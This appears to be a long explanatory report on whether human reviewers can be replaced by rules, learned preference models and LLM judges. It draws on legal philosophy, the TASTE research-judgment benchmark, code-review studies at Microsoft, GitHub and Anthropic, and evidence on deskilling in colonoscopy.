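The radiologists scored images on a scale, but scores from different reviewers are hard to combine because one reviewer's 3 may be another's 4. Developers therefore often show reviewers two pieces of work and ask which is better. To turn the answers into a judge, they commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each piece of work a score s, and the probability that a reviewer prefers A to B is

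P(A over B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows.

Suppose the maintainer of the calendar library compares two proposed changes. Change A adds a large, well-tested feature, and change B fixes a crash in ten lines. The model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) ≈ 69% that the maintainer prefers A. The maintainer prefers B. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, here −ln(0.31) ≈ 1.17.

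Training lowers the penalty by moving each score in proportion to the model's error, which is 0.69 here. With a step size of 0.5, A's score falls by 0.345 to 0.855, and B's rises by the same amount to 0.745. The model now gives the maintainer's choice a probability of about 47%. If the maintainer had preferred A, which had the higher score, each score would have moved by only 0.155.

In practice a neural network produces the scores, and training adjusts its weights, so the scores of similar changes move too. After thousands of comparisons the model may rank modest repairs above ambitious features, though nobody wrote that preference down. It may instead have learned only that short changes beat long ones, and this pair is consistent with either preference.

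Comparisons also omit some of what reviewers judge, by design. The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score has no effect. The model therefore learns how changes rank but not which are good enough to accept. A maintainer who would have declined both changes still has to choose one, and the data doesn't record that neither was warranted. Developers can restore this information by also collecting accept-or-decline verdicts. Disagreement is harder to restore. If 60% of reviewers prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, whether every reviewer found the choice close or two groups were each certain of opposite answers.

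### A test on research judgment

Choosing which research to pursue is a harder test than reading a mammogram, because it involves warrant and there is often no later diagnosis to settle who was right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark for this, built from proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

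Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher had the same preference only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement between researchers who had not talked to each other was 49%, so discussion alone did not help. Agreement rose to 68% only when Baig and colleagues limited the revised judgments to those in which a researcher reported strong confidence. They attribute 23% of the disagreements to different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, and 21% to different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. In another 17%, one of the researchers had misread the proposal.

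The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals, selected because a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices about 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals. The experts therefore share a standard, but it shows up mainly in the clearest cases. In less clear cases, there may be no common standard for a model to learn, however many examples it receives.

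The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of the pairs. The others, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than chance, with scores as low as 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the benchmark could easily miss a modest difference between models. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol clearly scored well below the researchers' 77%, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

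Part of the explanation may be that the models apply a different standard. Both the researchers and the models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often judged by that anyway, especially when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same setting, it was right on about 4 of the 18, much worse than guessing.

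The models also changed their answers with the order of the proposals, by up to 25 percentage points in the probability they gave.

*TASTE* is a weak test of learning from examples, however, because Baig and colleagues did not train any model on the researchers' verdicts. Instead, they only put some of the verdicts in the prompt, which helped some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Opus 5. The models' written justifications often relied on crude shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. A few examples in a prompt are very different from the thousands of scored images in the mammogram study, so the result mainly shows that general ability alone does not give a model this standard.

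Both the researchers and the models may also have performed below their best. One commenter on a LessWrong forum post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and had no web search. The researchers could also talk to each other and change their minds, whereas the models worked alone.

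In political science, models compare more favourably with experts. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models design studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly fail to choose better questions. They also mention other analyses in which AI's judgment about experiments already exceeds an expert baseline. Their own findings roughly separate how well a study is made from whether it is worth doing. Models seem to have learned a lot about good design from the research they were trained on. They probably learned less about which studies are worth doing, because the questions that researchers considered and dropped rarely appear in print.

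### What examples cannot teach

A model that learns from reviewers also learns their mistakes. Siviengphanom and colleagues' classifier predicted strong impressions of abnormality about as well on normal mammograms (AUC 0.82) as on the rest. Such impressions are false alarms when the image is normal, so the classifier had learned to predict false alarms as well as justified suspicions. Gandomkar and colleagues found that on normal images, a stronger first impression of abnormality went with a slightly more suspicious considered rating.

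Supporters of the view can answer that reviewers' random mistakes tend to cancel out in training, as they did in Goldberg's models of psychologists. Where outcomes are known, such as whether a biopsy found cancer, they can also train a model on those instead of on reviewers' verdicts. This answer is good for mammograms but much weaker for code and research proposals, where the outcome of a rejected item is usually unknown. Training on verdicts also does not remove a mistake that all the reviewers share.

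Another difficulty is that a model can learn only from differences that its examples contain. The early laser builders all copied a short lead, so a model trained on their working lasers could not have learned that the lead's length mattered. The same could happen with *TASTE*, where one model wrote all the proposals and filtered them before any researcher saw them. A judge trained on the researchers' choices would learn little about faults absent from those proposals, though proposals from people or other models might contain them.

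Developers can respond by collecting more varied examples, including some built to differ in a single respect. MYCIN's builders did something like this when they had the expert try new cases until the program failed. With the calendar library, the maintainer could compare short and long versions of the same repair, which would show whether the model was just rewarding brevity. The method works well once somebody suspects a particular confusion, but it would not have helped the laser builders, who did not know that the lead was worth varying.

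Finally, a learned judge returns a score, such as 0.4, without a reason that anyone can check or dispute. When a maintainer declines a change because of an old cache, by contrast, the volunteer can look up whether the maintainer is right about the cache. Developers can ask an LLM judge to explain its score, but the explanation may not describe what determined the score.

Human reasons are not fully reliable either. Experts' accounts of how they solve problems often mislead the people who build systems from them, and a radiologist acting on a first impression may have no reason to give. A learned judge at least allows experiments that would be impractical with a person. Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the proposals and hid the question, and found two biases without needing an explanation from the judge. Such experiments may well be better than asking a reviewer for reasons when the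 aim is to find general faults in a check. But they find only the biases that somebody thinks to test for, and the volunteer whose change scored 0.4 still does not know what to fix.

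## The view that no rule can anticipate every case

A written rule and a model trained on past verdicts both use earlier decisions to settle new cases. Some legal theorists and philosophers hold that this must sometimes fail, because a new case can raise a question that nobody considered when writing the rule or judging the examples. If so, a reviewer has to work out part of the judgment when the case arrives, and better interviews or more data could not recover that part beforehand.

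### Vehicles in the park

The best-known version of the argument uses an invented rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a general word such as "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases.

A car is in the core of the word's meaning, since nobody doubts that the word covers it. A camera that recognised cars could enforce this part of the rule.

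A bicycle is a less clear case. It carries a person on wheels, as a car does, but it is quiet and has no engine. The park keeper has to decide whether it is enough like a car in the ways that matter, and the word "vehicle" does not settle which ways those are. The town could define the word, but the definition would use general words with doubtful cases of their own.

An electric toy car is a still harder case for a rule that bans vehicles from a park. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart uses it to explain why lawmakers could not remove the doubt even in principle. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly unsettled too. When they excluded cars, they decided that quiet was worth more than driving through the park, but not whether it was worth more than a child's pleasure in a toy. Asking what they intended would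 not help, because they had no intention about toy cars. Whoever rules on the toy car is partly choosing what the rule is for. Hart calls this feature of rules their open texture.

The town could still settle the question by defining a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. That would ban the toy car and motorised wheelchairs from the park without anyone having considered either case. Hart describes this as settling issues "in advance, but also in the dark".

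Teaching by example leaves the same gap. Hart imagines a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy still has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses or where he puts the hat. He can do so because he has a general idea of what adults care about. A model trained only on verdicts about cars and buses would still give an answer for the toy car, even though none of those verdicts were about toys.

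The legal theorist Lon Fuller thought Hart had conceded too much to rules. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asks about a working military truck that local patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it isn't clear that a rule against vehicles should keep it out. Fuller also imagines a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Read literally, the law covers only the passenger. Fuller concludes that even easy cases are easy only because we can see what the rule is for.

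Code checks produce cases like Fuller's. Suppose the calendar library has a check that rejects any change that lowers test coverage, the share of lines that the tests run. The tests run 900 of the library's 1,000 lines, so coverage is 90%. A volunteer deletes 100 lines that the tests run but no user needs. Coverage falls to 800 out of 900, or about 89%, and the check rejects a useful clean-up. The rule clearly applies, but the maintainer introduced it to make people write tests for new code, and this change adds no code.

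Even if no rule can anticipate every case, rules may still work in most of them. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart was replying to legal realists, who he thought had exaggerated the uncertainty of law because they mostly studied disputed appeals. Most cases under a rule against vehicles in a park are clear, because they involve cars or people on foot. Schauer also points out that legal systems can differ in how strictly they follow a rule's wording. A project might reasonably keep the coverage check despite an occasional silly rejection, because volunteers can predict what the check will do.

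Hart also says that fixed rules work well for conduct in which one feature nearly always outweighs the circumstances, such as killing, where the exceptions are few and fairly easy to describe. They also suit matters where people mainly need to do the same thing, such as driving on the same side of the road. They work badly for setting a "fair rate" for a public service, because too many considerations affect it, in ways that vary by industry. By this test, developers can safely automate most formatting rules and a ban on publishing passwords in code. Warrant is more like a fair rate, since whether a feature should exist depends on who needs it, how much work it takes to maintain and what else the project plans.

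### Rules and their application

Hart's argument does not affect the clear cases, but a more radical argument in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) appears to cast doubt on them too. Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2, and whom the teacher has tested on numbers up to 1000. Asked to continue beyond 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and sincerely believes that this is the same procedure as before. The teacher can explain the rule with a further rule, such as "always add the same amount", but the pupil may misapply that one as well. Each explanation must also be applied, so no rule contains complete instructions for its own use.

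The philosopher Saul Kripke sharpened the puzzle in 1982. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Kripke's example. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and call the following operation "quaddition":

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum this person has ever done fits quaddition as well as addition, so no fact about their past answers makes 125 the right answer to 68 + 57 and 5 the wrong one. Any instruction they gave themselves is open to the same doubt.

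Wittgenstein still thought rules could be useful. A signpost is in order if it normally gets people where they are going, even though someone could in theory read it backwards. People usually follow a signpost, or the rule "add 2", without interpreting it, because they have trained in a common practice in which others correct their mistakes.

On this view, adding definitions to a rubric will never remove the need to interpret it, so at some point its writers learn more by trying it on cases and correcting the results. Any set of past verdicts also fits many different standards, so a model trained on a maintainer's verdicts on code changes of under 500 lines may reproduce all of them, yet treat a 5,000-line change in a way the maintainer would find absurd.

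The argument does not show that machines make worse reviewers than people. A test suite returns a result for every change without interpreting anything, but it cannot settle whether its results are right. People decide that by comparing the results with what they wanted. Maintainers cannot settle whether their own judgments are right either, because their minds contain no rule that applies itself. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine whose output matches addition is still not following the rule of addition, because it has no place in a practice where others can evaluate and correct it. Even if that is right, a pocket calculator is more reliable at sums than most people. In practice, someone must still be able to correct an automated check when it is wrong.

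### Experts and exceptions

In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, argued that people outgrow rules as they become experts. A novice chess player applies rules to features that anyone can recognise, for instance by adding up the values of the pieces. A competent player follows guidelines about patterns that take experience to see, such as a weakness on the king's side. A proficient player takes in the whole position, so that some patterns stand out and others hardly matter. An expert looks at the position and thinks of a move without applying a rule. In the last stage, mastery, the expert stops monitoring the performance and becomes absorbed in it.

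A rubric that adds up points resembles the novice's method. If Dreyfus and Dreyfus are right, asking experts for their rules may only produce the rules they learned as novices and no longer use. They cite a study of judges who set bail and pass sentence. In a laboratory the judges followed published guidelines, but in court they relied heavily on recommendations from attorneys and probation officers. Dreyfus and Dreyfus take this as evidence that experience had taught the judges to trust experts over rules. The judges may also have relied on recommendations because they were busy. Either way, a check built from what the judges did in the laboratory would not have reproduced their work in court.

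The five-stage account gives good reason to distrust rules that experts supply in interviews, but only weak reason to think that automation must fail. Most of the evidence for it comes from interviews, instruction manuals and performers' descriptions of their own experience, which cannot establish what the brain is doing. Dreyfus and Dreyfus concede that they have no argument in principle against unconscious rules. More importantly, a machine need not work as experts do. Chess programs, many of which rely largely on calculation, have long beaten the best human players. Responding to a situation as a whole does not guarantee accuracy either. In Goldberg's study, a sum of five scores outperformed the psychologists.

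Early AI researchers ran into the problem of exceptions when they tried to express common sense in logic. John McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), calls it the qualification problem. A rowboat will get someone across a river if it has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, but someone can always think of another condition. McCarthy illustrates this with a puzzle about getting six people across a river in a boat that seats two. An "inventive dunce" proposes using a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out, and then a helicopter. When told the solution, the dunce objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

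McCarthy's remedy was to let a program assume that nothing interferes except what its facts imply. Let P be the property of preventing the crossing, and A(P) the known facts about it. For any candidate property Φ, the program may assume:

if A(Φ) is true and everything with Φ also has P, then everything with P has Φ.

P applies to no more things than the facts require. If the only relevant fact is that a leak would prevent the crossing, the program concludes that nothing else would. It has to withdraw that conclusion if it learns about a broken oar, whereas in ordinary logic new facts never cancel a conclusion that was already proved.

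Using a test suite as a gate relies on much the same assumption, because the suite accepts a change unless one of the listed problems turns up. This is often sensible, but it misses problems that nobody listed, such as the calendar library's old cache. McCarthy notes that the assumption can serve as a fixed rule in a puzzle, but in life it is a conjecture that people should be ready to revise. An organisation that removes the reviewer may have nobody left to revise it.

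### The cost of deciding in advance

Although no rule covers every case, rule writers still have to decide how much to put in a rule. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the economist and legal scholar Kaplow (1992) treats this as a question of cost. In his account, lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before people act, whereas courts decide the content of a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to investigate and decide in advance, while standards usually cost more to apply, because that work recurs with each case. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often.

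Suppose the calendar library's maintainers want to control which new features they accept. A detailed rule takes 40 hours to write and 0.1 hours to apply to each change. A standard, "accept only features that enough users need", takes 2 hours to write and 0.5 hours to apply. For n changes, the rule takes 40 + 0.1n hours in total and the standard takes 2 + 0.5n, so the two take equal time at 95 changes.

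| Changes | Rule (hours) | Standard (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42 | 12 |
| 95 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| 500 | 90 | 252 |

If the rule wrongly decides 4 more changes in every 100 than the standard does, and each mistake takes up 5 hours, the extra mistakes add 0.2 hours per change and the rule breaks even only at 190 changes. With 8 extra mistakes per 100, it never breaks even. The maintainer could reduce the mistakes by writing a more detailed rule, but that would take longer. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as separate from the choice between rules and standards, because both a rule and a court's application of a standard can be simple or detailed.

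In practice, Kaplow's analysis resolves much of the difficulty Hart raises. If electric toy cars appear in the park once in ten years, the town is right not to write a rule for them, because a keeper can decide when one appears. But this works only if the park still has a keeper. Removing the reviewer saves the cost of applying the standard, but it also removes the cheapest way of handling rare cases.

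### Language models and vague standards

An LLM judge seems to avoid this problem, because its developers can give it the vague standard itself and need not list bicycles, toy cars or broken oars. In the example above, if the judge takes the equivalent of 0.01 hours per change and decides as well as the maintainer, the standard takes 2 + 0.01n hours, which is less than the rule takes however many changes there are. A rule keeps one advantage that Kaplow identified, because people can find out beforehand what it requires. A project could give volunteers some of this advance knowledge by letting them run the judge before they submit anything.

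Current language models largely answer the qualification problem as McCarthy posed it, because they do not need to be told that the river has no convenient bridge or that boats come with oars. They can also take a rule's purpose into account, so a model judge given the reason the station banned sleeping could release the dozing passenger. But general knowledge cannot supply a particular fact that nobody gave them, such as the history of the cache or a professor's broken leg.

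The evidence on how well models apply vague standards is mixed. GPT-5 agreed with the exam tutor more closely than the staged system with its explicit criteria did, but most models could not reliably pick the research proposals that experts preferred. Models can also fail to apply an exact rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a test in which Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, had to judge whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The prompt told it to scan from left to right and answer "false" on finding a counterexample. This helped on short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on longer ones. This failure is unrelated to open texture, since everyone agrees on the right answer, and a stronger model or a few lines of code would probably fix it.

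Better models would not solve the problem of the toy car. If the town has never decided between quiet and children's play, a model's verdict allowing the toy makes that choice for the town. Another model, or the next version of the same one, might give a different verdict, and nothing in the rule would show which was right. Hart wrote that in such cases "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". A park keeper who decides has the authority to do so and a superior who can reverse the decision, and will probably remember it when the next toy car arrives.

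A town could give a model that authority. It would have to make a named person responsible for the verdicts, with the power to overturn them, and keep a record so that similar cases are treated alike. It would also have to notice when the model had made a new choice. This is harder because a new choice, such as allowing a toy car, appears in the same form as a routine application of the rule, such as forbidding a lorry.

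One remedy is for the judge to refer unfamiliar cases to a person. If the calendar library's judge referred 10 out of 500 changes, the maintainer would spend 5 hours reviewing them at half an hour each, instead of 250 hours reviewing all 500. This approach depends on whether the judge can recognise unfamiliar cases. High agreement with past verdicts is poor evidence that it can, because past verdicts contain few such cases and none of the kinds that have not arisen yet.

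## The view that review does more than reach a verdict

The arguments so far have been about whether a check can match or improve on a reviewer's verdicts. Suppose the calendar library installs a check that accepts exactly the changes its maintainer would have accepted, including unfamiliar ones. According to a fourth view, the project still loses something, because reviewing a change also affects the people who take part.

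When the maintainer declined the cache, the volunteer learned that the library once had one and why it failed. The maintainer learned that at least one person wanted the library to run faster. The volunteer could also have argued and perhaps changed the maintainer's mind. An automated check that returned only "declined" would have given the same result but none of these benefits.

On this view, review maintains a shared understanding of the project and teaches the people who work on it. It also makes someone answerable for each decision, so that person has to give reasons for it and correct it if it was wrong. Review also lets the standard change, which is a problem for the idea of a perfect check. Reviewers revise their standards partly because of the cases and arguments they meet in review, so a maintainer who stops reviewing will probably hold different standards in three years, or hardly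 any. The check can match every verdict up to the day it replaces the maintainer, but after that it is unclear what it should match.

### What programmers say review is for

Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird's 2013 study of code review at Microsoft described the goals of review as finding defects, improving the code, passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and sharing ownership of the code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) still cites these goals. According to DX, a company that researches developers' productivity, most of the developers in the Microsoft study gave finding defects as a main reason for review, but only 14% of review comments were about defects. More than half of the developers said they used reviews to explore alternative solutions. Finding defects may still matter a lot, since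 one comment about a serious bug may be worth more than twenty about naming.

Google makes a stronger claim in a book chapter about its own practice. It puts more weight on whether other engineers can understand a change than on checking correctness, which it reports is not the main benefit it gets from review. Each change needs three kinds of approval, though one person often gives all of them. Another engineer confirms that the code works and can be understood, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that it belongs there, and someone trained in the programming language approves the style. Owners ask, for example, whether their team has the expertise to maintain the code.

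The reviewer is usually the first person other than the author to read a code change. If the reviewer can't follow it, later readers probably won't either. An LLM judge might predict this confusion accurately, but no second person would understand the code as a result.

Much of this benefit was accidental. Addy Osmani, who later helped write the Claude Code team's account of its reviews, argues in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that review kept pace with new code only because experienced programmers could read code faster than junior ones could write it. Teams learned how their systems fitted together as a side effect. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher making a similar argument. Anyone who wanted to change a colleague's storage code used to have to read it and ask questions, which was slow. Ronacher writes that "this friction synchronizes people." He accepts that much of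 the slowness was waste, but thinks some of it was how colleagues found out whether they still agreed about the system.

These accounts establish what programmers value in review. They don't establish that teams with less review understand their code less well.

### Mentoring after AI began writing the code

Newman and colleagues asked how review had changed since AI began writing much of the code. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of whom they chose for their heavy review loads, and surveyed another 2,590 in July and August 2026. The questions about the purposes of review went to a smaller group of 322:

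| Statement about review since AI-assisted coding | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| It feels less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| It is less valuable for learning new coding approaches | 50% | 28% |
| It is less valuable for keeping up an understanding of the codebase | 43% | 38% |

The last difference is not statistically significant. One interviewee called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product" and so hesitated to let an AI reviewer run unattended.

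The interviews suggest that mentoring has suffered because authors often hand a reviewer's comments to the AI agent that wrote the code. One reviewer complained of being "just a pass through back to these LLMs". Developers also reported a change in how often authors were unable to explain their own changes, with 49% saying it happened more often and 26% less often.

But the same survey gives little sign that quality has suffered as a result. If authors were learning less, they might be expected to repeat their mistakes. Some interviewees did see more repetition, but in the survey 32% of developers saw the same kinds of mistake less often than before, and 24% saw them more often. AI tools may be correcting the mistakes before review, which would improve the code whether or not its author learns anything. Of the developers who were asked, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their own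 reviewing, and 4% thought it had made it worse.

All these figures are based on recollection, only 9% of the people invited took part, and the company still has people review code. Mentoring apparently declined there even though the human reviewers stayed, which counts against a simple version of the fourth view. Keeping a human reviewer does not preserve teaching if the author only passes messages to a machine.

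### The Copilot reviewer on GitHub

In February 2025 GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, introduced Copilot Reviewer, an AI reviewer that comments on proposed changes but leaves a human maintainer to decide whether to merge them. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, treated its gradual spread as a natural experiment. Their data covers 3,937 mainly Python projects from March 2024 to February 2026, with 689 maintainers who started using the reviewer and 1,902 who did not.

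The study used difference-in-differences. If adopters go from 20 to 26 reviewed changes a month while other maintainers go from 20 to 24 over the same period, the estimated effect of adoption is (26 − 20) − (24 − 20) = 2 extra changes a month. Subtracting the second change removes any trend that affects both groups equally.

On this measure, maintainers' work grew. After adoption, they reviewed about 10% more changes and handled about 14% more review comments per change, though Copilot may have written some of those comments. Submissions by people rose by about 8% and submissions by bots by about 5%. These percentages are rough because Xu, Medappa and Tunc added one to every count before taking logarithms. That distorts percentages when counts are small, as the monthly counts of bot changes were for most maintainers.

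The averages also don't show that submissions by people jumped in the first month but eventually fell below those in the comparison group, while bot submissions kept rising. People's changes also got smaller, with about 14% fewer added lines and 34% fewer files.

To study speed, Xu, Medappa and Tunc estimated hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which open changes are merged. Human changes that Copilot had reviewed had a ratio of 1.042, meaning maintainers merged them at a rate about 4% higher than changes without a Copilot review. Bot changes that Copilot had reviewed had a ratio of 0.785, a rate about 21% lower. However, both ratios use the same comparison group, which mixes human and bot changes, so part of the bot result may only reflect that maintainers merge bots' changes more slowly in general.

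The drop in human submissions would be expected under the fourth view if volunteers contribute partly to get a response from another person. Xu, Medappa and Tunc also cite a 2022 study by Mairieli Wessel and colleagues, in which projects that adopted simple rule-based review bots merged more changes but had less communication between maintainers and contributors. But nobody asked the volunteers why they submitted less, and some may just have handed routine chores to bots. Most of the bots were rule-based programs that open routine changes, so the results provide little evidence about AI agents. Maintainers also chose when to adopt the reviewer, and those expecting a busy few months may have been more inclined to adopt it.

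The experiment is better evidence about workload. Adding a check may not free people for teaching or discussion, because it can attract more work. Newman and colleagues similarly found that keeping up with the volume was no easier for developers who used AI for review.

### Losing the skill to review

To correct an automated check or revise its standard, an organisation needs people who can still judge the work without the check. They may lose that ability if they rarely practise. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

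In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that the study covered 19 experienced doctors and looked only at colonoscopies they did without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

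The outcome matters to patients, since a missed adenoma can become a cancer. But the researchers did not randomly assign anybody to use AI, and they had no comparison group of centres without it. The patients whom doctors examined without AI may have differed once AI was available, and the season or some other trend could also have contributed to the decline. Three months is too short to show whether it would last.

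A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
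| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors find polyps while they were using it. Their detection rate seems to stay higher afterwards, but mostly because the doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few examinations in the last phase. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03), so the doctors had neither learned from the AI nor become worse without it.

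For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but the Polish interval ran from 0.53 to 0.89, so both studies are compatible with a smaller loss. The two studies also counted different things, and the Norwegian one had no comparison group either.

Deskilling is therefore possible, but these studies don't establish it. In both, the doctors still did every examination themselves. A reviewer replaced by an automated check gets much less practice, and neither study tested that situation.

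### Sending each change to the right check

Some organisations reply that people should review only the changes that need human review. The Claude Code team at Anthropic states this practice most clearly, in a post on its blog dated 15 October 2026. Willison quotes the post's central argument, that whether a person read the code is "an imprecise proxy" for two better questions: what could go wrong with the change, and which check, automated or human, is right for catching it.

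In the original post, Osmani, Lunt and Wang describe how this works. Before anyone proposes a change, Claude runs the tests and a second AI agent reviews the code without having seen the earlier work. Every proposed change then goes through automatic tests, an AI review for bugs and another for security. A classifier estimates the risk and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, and some parts of the code always need a person's approval. After a change is merged, Anthropic's staff use the new version before the public does, and the team can quickly switch off or undo whatever breaks.

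The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that the whole system kept defects under control, but it doesn't show how much routing contributed, because the team was also improving its AI reviewer and its other checks.

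Meta has a similar system, called RADAR, for changes of low to medium risk. DX reports that RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. The merged changes had to be undone about a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. RADAR handles the safer changes, so these rates should be lower even if its review adds nothing. RADAR's developers warn that as automation expands, people may share less knowledge through review.

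A simple calculation shows what routing by risk can overlook. Let p be the probability that a change has a fault the automated checks missed, d the share of such faults a human reviewer would catch, L the hours of work that a missed fault causes, and c the hours the review takes. Reviewing for defects is worthwhile if

p·d·L > c.

Suppose a routine change to the calendar library has p = 1%, d = 50% and L = 20 hours. Human review takes half an hour and saves 0.1 hours on average, so the maintainer should skip it. For a change to how the library stores passwords, p might be 5% and L 400 hours, with d unchanged. Review then saves 10 hours on average and is well worth the half hour.

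Now let k be the hours saved later because a second person understands the change. The condition becomes

p·d·L + k > c,

and the routine change is worth reading if k is more than 0.4 hours. Counting incidents and undone changes helps the team estimate p·d·L within weeks, but tells it almost nothing about k. That value may appear only when the author leaves, or when something breaks and a colleague has to repair it.

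Osmani, Lunt and Wang list two jobs for review, finding problems and building a shared understanding of the code, and say that their article is mainly about the first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights their claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That is probably true of most large programs. It matters more whether, for each part, at least one available person understands it well enough to repair it.

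Routing could take k into account, but it would have to select changes differently, because risk and educational value are different. A newcomer may learn more from a small, typical repair than from a dangerous change to the security code. And k probably shrinks as people read more changes of the same kind, so a team could keep much of the benefit by reading a sample.

### Who answers for the verdict

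Routing also leaves open who is responsible for changes that no second person has read. DX quotes a developer who would not hand the final decision to AI because "my approval puts my name on it". But the responsible person need not be a reviewer. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about changes written by AI. Most of the respondents' requests concerned the contributor. They were willing to review such a change if it was limited in scope, came with reasons and evidence that it worked, and had an identifiable person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged.

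The Claude Code team has a similar principle, "You land it, you own it", where landing a change means merging it. This may be all the accountability a project needs for accepted changes, because whoever merges the code has to fix it if it breaks, and so has a reason to check it carefully first.

If a check wrongly declines a volunteer's change, such as one that adds a cache, nobody lands the change, so the volunteer has no owner to ask about it. A project can address this by naming a person who hears appeals and can overturn the check. That person needs enough time to hear appeals and enough knowledge of the project to disagree with the check. An LLM judge can also give reasons and reconsider them, and may do so more patiently than a busy maintainer, but somebody still has to decide what happens when the volunteer and the judge disagree.

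### Could teaching be separate from review?

The same reply applies to teaching. Review was not designed as a course, and what an author learns depends on which changes happen to come up. A team could instead hold regular walkthroughs of the code, train newcomers and write down what experienced members know. Automation can even encourage teams to write this knowledge down. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 40% of developers had documented unwritten knowledge about their codebase to ease review, or seen others do it. Such documents help AI agents as well as people, and record much of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, such as the reason for dropping the old cache.

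Teams may not keep up the practices meant to replace the benefits of human review. Atomic Object's *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment* describes a software team that made human review optional, so that an AI tool's approval was enough to merge a change. The team agreed on some norms to preserve the benefits of review, then abandoned most of them within a few weeks. Developers stopped sharing their changes with each other and stopped asking for human review, even for the riskier changes they had agreed should have it.

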